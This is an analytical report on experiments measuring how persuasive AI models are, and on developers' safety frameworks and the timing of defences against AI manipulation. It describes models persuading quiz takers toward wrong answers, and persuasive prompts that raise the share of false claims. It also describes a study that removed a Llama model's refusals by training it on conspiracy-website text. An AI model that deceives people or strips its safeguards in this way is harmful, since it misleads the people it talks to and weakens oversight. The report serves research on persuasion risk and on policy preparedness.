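Choosing among replies added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two of Meta's open-weight Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance. Choosing among replies added less to developers' own models, about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

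The researchers also compared eight prompts. The most effective, which told the model to present a lot of facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the simple prompt. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points.

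Anyone can change a prompt for free, and a group with modest resources could train a small open-weight model. For such a group, either step may increase persuasiveness more than waiting for the next generation of models would.

### The cost in accuracy

The fact-heavy prompt worked by getting models to make more claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The researchers used a model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims, and on a sample, its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

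Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the fact-heavy prompt, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points more than for GPT-3.5, a model over two years older. OpenAI's own tests had found that GPT-4 made fewer factual errors than GPT-3.5, but those tests did not involve persuasion.

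The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up facts, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts probably runs out of true ones it can recall. A propagandist who asks only for evidence may therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

### Paid persuaders against Claude and DeepSeek

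Opinions on policy have no correct answer, so they are a poor test of deception. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions instead, in an experiment with 1,242 participants. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

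A later experiment tested DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This experiment had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared the model with those in the Claude experiment, using only the question types that both experiments included. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer that the persuader argued for.

| Model and aim | Model | Human persuaders | Difference (points) |
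|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | +3.5 |
| Claude, wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek, right answer | 91.9% | 89.8% | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek, wrong answer | 34.7% | 28.2% | +6.5 |

Both models had a larger advantage over human persuaders when they argued for the wrong answer. Part of the reason may be that quiz takers already got most questions right, which left little room to improve. In the Claude experiment, quiz takers who worked alone were right 70% of the time. Human persuaders arguing for wrong answers lowered that by 7.8 percentage points, and Claude lowered it by 15.1.

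Quiz takers became more resistant to the models as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about four on the tenth. DeepSeek's lead of seven points had disappeared by then. Most of the decline came on questions where the model argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice less often afterward, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Quiz takers did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way.

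DeepSeek v3 came out about two months after the version of Claude in the experiment, and its advantage over people was smaller than Claude's. But the two models faced different quiz takers and partly different questions, so the results don't show which is more persuasive or whether either developer's next model would do better.

### A meta-analysis of seven studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of seven suitable studies, including the Claude experiment, with 17,422 participants in total. The studies gave 12 comparisons between a model and human persuaders. On average, models and people were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance.

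They also found no significant difference between the GPT-3 family (including GPT-3.5), the GPT-4 family, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 (p = 0.596). This is weak evidence that the families are equally persuasive, because each had only three to five comparisons. The estimated difference between the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families ranged from 0.25 standard deviations in GPT-4's favour to 0.12 in GPT-3's. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a range from a six-point advantage for GPT-4 to a three-point advantage for GPT-3. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would fall within that range.

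The studies also tested the model families in different formats, using a single message in every GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comparison and a conversation in every Claude comparison. The human persuaders differed too, so a model could look worse only because it was compared with better ones.

When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format and subject, the GPT-3 family appeared more persuasive than the GPT-4 family. They warn against relying on this comparison because they fitted several factors to only 12 results.

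Liu and colleagues cite one study, by Esin Durmus and others at Anthropic in 2024, that did find each new generation of models more persuasive than the last. It is not among the seven studies in the meta-analysis.

### Debaters, canvassers and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tests newer models against much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

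The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. One group had been selected through a tournament with 1,154 competitors. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
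|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point after coaching, but that could have been chance. In the first two experiments, which included everyone in the table except the canvassers, no individual had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

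The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its average reply was 294 words long and appeared almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Language models could already write faster than people years before this experiment, so the AI's lead doesn't show that newer models persuade better than older ones. The limited version is more informative because some of the most capable models available argued no better than a coached debater when limited to about the same number of words.

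Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models they tested, as consistently the best performer. That fits the idea that newer models persuade better, although the reason could be Anthropic's post-training rather than the model's general capability. The study's main results combine the models.

Differences between the studies also make it hard to compare models across time. The AI's average effect in the first two of these experiments was 13.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the most persuasive model in the previous year's table. But the 2026 models always had the fact-heavy prompt, the debaters had picked issues that were easy to argue, and the conversations were longer. Any of these could account for the two-point difference.

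The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. A pound that the experimenters have just handed over is easy to give away, so the result may not extend to larger sums or to votes.

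The format also favoured the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text, and people could not type while they waited for a reply. A professional with prepared answers to paste in could have sent more information. All the persuaders were strangers to their audience, and a friend or a doctor might do better.

The most worrying result for deceptive uses is that participants were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when a larger share of its claims were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. People did learn to discount a deceptive model in the quiz experiment, but they often knew the right answer, and few people can check statistics about public policy in the middle of a conversation.

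### An experiment on successive training stages

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of what each stage of post-training adds to a model's persuasiveness. The researchers began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other.

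They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these three stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Each person read texts on ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each one. All the texts from models were tailored to the reader.

| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
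| The same model after training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after training on pairs of arguments | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the change by 73%, a modest effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Training on pairs added almost nothing. The pairs came from the same collection as the persuasive arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

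These results are almost the reverse of those from 2025, when imitating successful conversations barely helped and choosing between possible replies helped a good deal. The methods differed in many ways, so both results could be right. Both sets of results show that a small model with the right training can match or beat a much larger one.

GPT-4's result is hard to believe, because it did no better than neutral text despite having a persuasive prompt and personal details about each reader. Models of similar quality have changed people's minds in much larger experiments. In a supplementary analysis, Dalmiere and colleagues also estimate that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the neutral text at low, middle and high levels of initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the equal averages in the table. They did not preregister the study, and the data violated several assumptions of their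 planned statistical test. The study is better evidence about training a small model than about GPT-4.

### How old the evidence is when it arrives

Experiments on people take time, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime.

| Study | Newest model tested | Model released | Study published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | June 2024 | 3 months |
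| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 months |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | DeepSeek v3 | December 2024 | Revised version, 2026 | At least 12 months |
| Hölbling and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2025, after a search that ended on 22 May | 3 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, March 2025 version | March 2025 | July 2025 | 4 months |
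| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | October 2026 | 27 months |

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, so its delay may be slightly shorter than four months. The quickest teams published within about two months of their last conversation. Their experiments took longer, running for five months in the 2025 study and seven in the 2026 study.

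Even four months is a long time at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 weeks after the 2025 preprint and gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners in the same month as the 2026 preprint. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also says that studies of political persuasion have mostly tested earlier generations of models.

Testing persuasion on a model instead of on people would be much faster. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to persuade Llama-3.1-8B and found that stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, did substantially better. Forty-five people reviewed some of the conversations and found Llama's changes of mind mostly reasonable. But a model that responds reasonably may still not respond as people do. Cheng and You cite the work by Durmus and others, in which models' ratings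 of persuasiveness matched people's poorly.

None of the experiments in the table tested GPT-6, so any estimate of its persuasiveness is an extrapolation. The evidence suggests that it could be a few points more persuasive than its predecessors, mainly if its post-training leads it to include more facts in each reply. Its 17-point lead over GPT-5 on the capabilities index is little evidence of how persuasive it is.

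### Ceilings, fading effects and attention

In the 2025 study, the 500 conversations that combined the most effective models, prompts and training had an average effect of 15.9 points, above the 12-point ceiling from 2024. Among people who had started out opposed, the average was 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the claims in the 500 conversations were inaccurate.

Persuasion may still have a limit not far above this. In the 2026 study, it rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. The unlimited AI made about three times as many claims as the limited one and gained 4.2 points. To gain another 4.2 points by adding claims, it would need to make about 114 in a 14-minute conversation, or one every seven seconds. People can't take in claims that fast, so a much more persuasive model would have to persuade in some other way.

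Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered about their political attitudes, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment left no detectable effect after four and a half months. This may not matter to a propagandist who wants to sway a vote next week, but changing a country's opinions for good would require repeated conversations, and nobody knows whether their effects add up.

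The greatest difficulty may be getting people to talk to a chatbot at all. Participants were paid about £12 an hour, or about £2.80 for 14 minutes, while GPT-6 Luna could write the AI's side of a typical conversation, roughly 1,800 words, for about a tenth of a US cent. Outside a paid study, people can close the window, and few would choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a stranger. Researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive, so a chatbot that does hold someone's attention may not need to hide that it is an AI.

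How many people a model reaches can therefore matter more than which model it is. If an older model moves people by 9 points and a newer one by 12, a propagandist can make up the difference by having the older model talk to a third more people.

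## Preparing for persuasive and deceptive uses of the next model

The case for preparing before anyone has seen the next model rests on four premises:

1. AI models keep getting more capable.
2. More capable models are more useful for persuading and deceiving people.
3. The next model will arrive soon.
4. Defences take longer to build than the next model takes to arrive.

If each premise were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%. That could still justify precautions that take few resources, but probably not ones that take many.

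Progress may slow, because post-training compute cannot keep growing tenfold every four months. But even at the pace before April 2024, models would gain about 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 18 months. The best reason to doubt that capability will keep rising is that it has nearly stalled before. Orion disappointed OpenAI, but the company then found other methods. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026, but the pauses lasted weeks.

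The link between capability and persuasion is the weakest part of the argument. In the versions that developers released, more training compute made no reliable difference to how persuasive models were, and a small model trained to persuade could match a much larger one. However, more capable models could help propagandists reach more people. Most influence operations fail because few people see them, and getting attention takes work, such as running accounts, pitching articles and answering replies. Models that can complete longer tasks might do more of that work even if their arguments got no better. The operations that OpenAI has exposed don't yet show this happening on a large scale. But models already out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations in early 2026, so some defences are worth building even if the next model is no more persuasive.

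GPT-5 arrived almost a year after forecasters expected it, and GPT-6 came earlier than they expected. The GPT-5 delay is weak evidence that the next model will be slow to come, because forecasters were predicting the release of a model with that name, and a propagandist can use any company's model.

Finally, a company can ban an account in a day, and defences based on account signals don't need rebuilding for each new model. But a company can act quickly only if it has already built the means to detect abuse. Research and rules take longer. The European Union published its code of practice for AI developers in July 2025. A year later, officials and developers were discussing how information on real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

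### Whether manipulation counts as a severe risk

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards to apply. The developers disagree about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

OpenAI initially tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. A model would reach the highest level, Critical, if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

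In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
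- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet the criteria but did not go through them one by one. Persuasion most obviously falls short on severity, since no influence operation OpenAI has exposed is known to have caused harm close to that standard. Propaganda also worked long before 2021, and most of the attitude change in experiments fades within months. But a country can't rerun an election when voters later change their minds, so even a temporary effect could do permanent harm.

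OpenAI still bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. It argues that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as technical standards for recording where content came from.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with part of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI. He also reported that a response from OpenAI's own model o3 included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a "research category", OpenAI's label for abilities it studies but that don't yet meet its criteria. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

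The framework still covers one form of deception. OpenAI's research category for long-range autonomy includes a model's ability to trick people when necessary, for example during a cyberattack.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by introducing a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the level exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

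The EU goes further and makes manipulation one of four risks that developers who sign its code must always assess, as CSET explains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition covers only manipulation aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

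Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation and sorts models into tiers by capability. The company wrote it to comply with regulations including SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic also has a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### What triggers a new evaluation

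OpenAI, Google and the signatories of the EU code all assess a new frontier model before releasing it. They differ more in how they treat later versions.

OpenAI tests an update if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly far, and tests a model again after a major change in how people can use it, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It does not usually require extra safeguards for its own fine-tuned versions of a model that it has already judged safe enough. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Further training can make the same model more persuasive, so his criticism would be especially relevant to persuasion if OpenAI still tracked it.

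After a post-training run, Google checks whether the new version is materially more capable, using evidence such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment if the gain could undermine its earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable. This check could miss a change in persuasion alone, such as the 3.5-point gain between two versions of GPT-4o. Google may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities, which would help detect such a change if they included manipulation.

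Under the EU code, developers must report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip a report if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed or if they will release a more capable model within a month. They must also reassess a model when further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer could undermine their case that the risk is acceptable.

The code's signatories also run lighter tests during development, at points they choose. They can set these points by date, stage of development or amount of training compute, but the European Commission does not require a test at any particular multiple of compute.

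The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the Act's stricter rules. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeded that threshold. Meta used far less compute to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama that researchers later made as persuasive as GPT-4o. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small model trained specifically to persuade.

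Anthropic also planned to publish a Risk Report every three to six months when it rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026.

Frequent releases make persuasion particularly hard to test. OpenAI wants automated evaluations that can keep up with its releases, supplemented by slower expert studies. But AI judges have been poor at predicting what persuades people, so a reliable test needs human participants.

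Google DeepMind (2026) described a method for such tests. It used the same basic design as earlier persuasion experiments but also measured how often the model attempted manipulation.

Basic tests of this kind need not be expensive. Participants in the 2026 debate experiments earned £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. At that rate, testing two models on 1,000 people each would cost £5,600 in pay, plus the cost of staff and computing. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the test would measure the difference between the models to within about 2.2 points, which is precise enough to detect a change as large as GPT-4o's.

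### The margin for later improvement

A model can become more dangerous after its developer tests it, because users find better prompts or connect it to new tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single test result as a lower limit on what a model can do. It also begins work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding that it has.

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the threshold. For some risks, including biological weapons but not manipulation, Google also tracks a lower level at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm.

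The EU code's signatories must include a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, weaknesses in the tests and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but each developer decides how large the margin is. For manipulation, they must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any of their existing ones, and can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

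Anthropic's voluntary policy originally tied specific safeguards to fixed levels of capability. Since rewriting it in February, Anthropic has relied more on a published roadmap of planned safety work. GovAI, a research group, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice. It thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

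| Rules | Position on manipulation | Main trigger for a new assessment | Margin for later gains | Latest position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed from the framework in April 2025 | New frontier model, large capability gain or major change in access | Early work on safeguards; no fixed size | Still rating models against its thresholds in November |
| Google | Exploratory critical level | New frontier model or material capability gain | Alert threshold just below the critical level | Version 3.1, published in April |
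| European Commission | One of four risks that signatories must assess | New model, material change or six months | Safety margin and forecasts of higher risk tiers | Fourth meeting of signatories in July |
| Anthropic | Covered in its compliance framework | Risk Reports every three to six months under its voluntary policy | Roadmap of planned safety work | Version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, in effect since July |

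The policies are also still changing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Anyone who plans a defence around one company's policy has to allow for it changing before the defence is ready.

### An 18-month defence

The record ECI score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. If a government starts building a defence against today's best models and takes 18 months to finish it, then at that rate the best models will score 21 to 22.5 points higher by the time it is ready. That is nearly the 24-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

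| Delay | Example | Expected rise in the record ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | From a model's release to a fast study of its persuasiveness | 4.7–5 points |
| 6 months | Usual maximum between reports under the EU code | 7–7.5 points |
| 12 months | Maximum between reviews of Google's framework | 14–15 points |
| 15 months | From Goldstein and colleagues' workshop to their publication | 17.5–18.8 points |
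| 18 months | The defence in this example | 21–22.5 points |
| 27 months | From the release of Llama-3.1-8B to Dalmiere and colleagues' study of it | 31.5–33.8 points |

The best model will also change several times. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, each record-holder stayed ahead for nearly three months on average. At that rate, the lead would change about six times in 18 months. GPT-4 raised the average by holding the record for almost a year. The median lead was about seven weeks, which would give about 11 changes, but the median is a poor guide to the number of changes because it ignores how long the longest leads lasted.

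The example assumes that progress continues at the same rate, that the builders never update their design, and that propagandists use the strongest model available. The second assumption need not hold if builders test each new model as they work. The third is often false, since a cheap older model may be good enough for propaganda.

Nobody has established how ECI points convert into persuasive effect, so we can't infer from a 22-point rise in the ECI how much more persuasive models become.

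The delay would also hurt a detector of AI-written text much more than a system that looks for linked accounts.

### What restricted access buys

A developer can try to gain time by limiting who can use a new model. But Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best models overall. Once an open-weight model is about as capable as the restricted one, propagandists can use it instead.

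If a defence takes 18 months to build and restricted access provides four of those months, work has to start 14 months before the restricted model appears. Starting when the developer finishes training would usually be too late. Even if the developer then spent seven months preparing the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, defenders would have only 11 months in total.

The four-month lag is an estimate for general capability, and the lag in persuasion could be shorter. Researchers made a Llama model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that was a month newer, although they didn't publish their method until 2025.

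The lag could also grow if companies stop releasing their best models openly, or shrink if a strong open-weight model appears unexpectedly. OpenAI gained about six months by releasing GPT-2 in stages.

Some of the rules take open-weight models into account. The EU code's commitments on protecting a model from theft stop applying once an open-weight model surpasses it. Google considers whether other public models have the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. This is reasonable for a single company, but one careless release can then weaken the case for caution at other companies. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment if it says so publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

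Keeping a model off public download also helps its developer catch misuse, as OpenAI did with the International Burke Institute.

### Release dates and measured capability

It is hard to choose a release date to plan around, even though a date is a target everyone can understand. A team that aimed for the 2023 median forecast for GPT-5 would have been almost a year early, and one that used the November 2025 median for GPT-6 would have been almost nine months late.

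Planners can do better by using the whole forecast. Let a be the cost of each month that a defence is ready too early and b the cost of each month that it is late. The readiness date with the lowest expected cost is the one by which the chance of release is

a / (a + b)

If being a month late is three times as bad as being a month early, the team should aim to be ready by the start of the forecast's interquartile range, when there is a 25% chance that the model is already out. If the two are equally bad, it should aim for the median.

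This rule allows for uncertainty but can't correct a bad forecast. Aiming for the 25% point would have made the team 446 days early for GPT-5 and 54 days late for GPT-6. A named release may also be the wrong event to plan for, because OpenAI gave GPT-6 to different customers at different times and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

A plan tied to measured capability avoids these problems, but it has to start well before models reach the dangerous level. If capability rises by r points a year, a defence takes L years to build and tests are I years apart, the alarm should go off at

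alert level = dangerous level − r × (L + I)

Suppose that models will become dangerous at an ECI score of 200. If scores rise by 15 points a year, a defence takes 18 months to prepare, and tests take place every six months, work on the defence should start when a model scores 170. GPT-6 Astra already scores 167. The score of 200 is invented, but the example shows how large a margin may need to be.

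The calculation is much harder for persuasion because its growth is irregular. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the 2025 study's estimate for all models implies that persuasive effect grows by about 1.1 percentage points a year, or 2.2 points over two years. But GPT-4o gained 3.5 points between two versions seven months apart, so a margin based on the long-term trend would have been too small.

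For persuasion, it therefore makes sense to test models on fixed dates and choose safeguards based on the results. The EU code comes closest to this because it combines reports every six months with measurable risk tiers. A fixed schedule would also cover updates released under an existing model's name, provided developers run manipulation tests with human participants each time.

### The costs of preparing too early

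An early defence costs money to maintain, and it may address the wrong threat or be obsolete before anyone needs it.

Early warnings can cause harm. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 may have done so by prompting talk of misuse. Warnings that don't come true can also make officials less willing to listen to later ones, and some had already dismissed fears about AI when GPT-5 seemed disappointing.

Rules can also block legitimate persuasion. In the 2026 donation experiment, Claude raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, and a broad ban on persuasive chatbots would have stopped that fundraising as well as political manipulation. Google argues against very costly security for models that reach its manipulation level, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. That argument is stronger if work on those defences has already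 started.

These costs are lowest for defences that are useful against existing models and don't depend on who wrote a message. Finding networks of fake accounts, checking whether a think tank's listed authors work for it, and running regular persuasion tests would be useful even if the next model came a year late.
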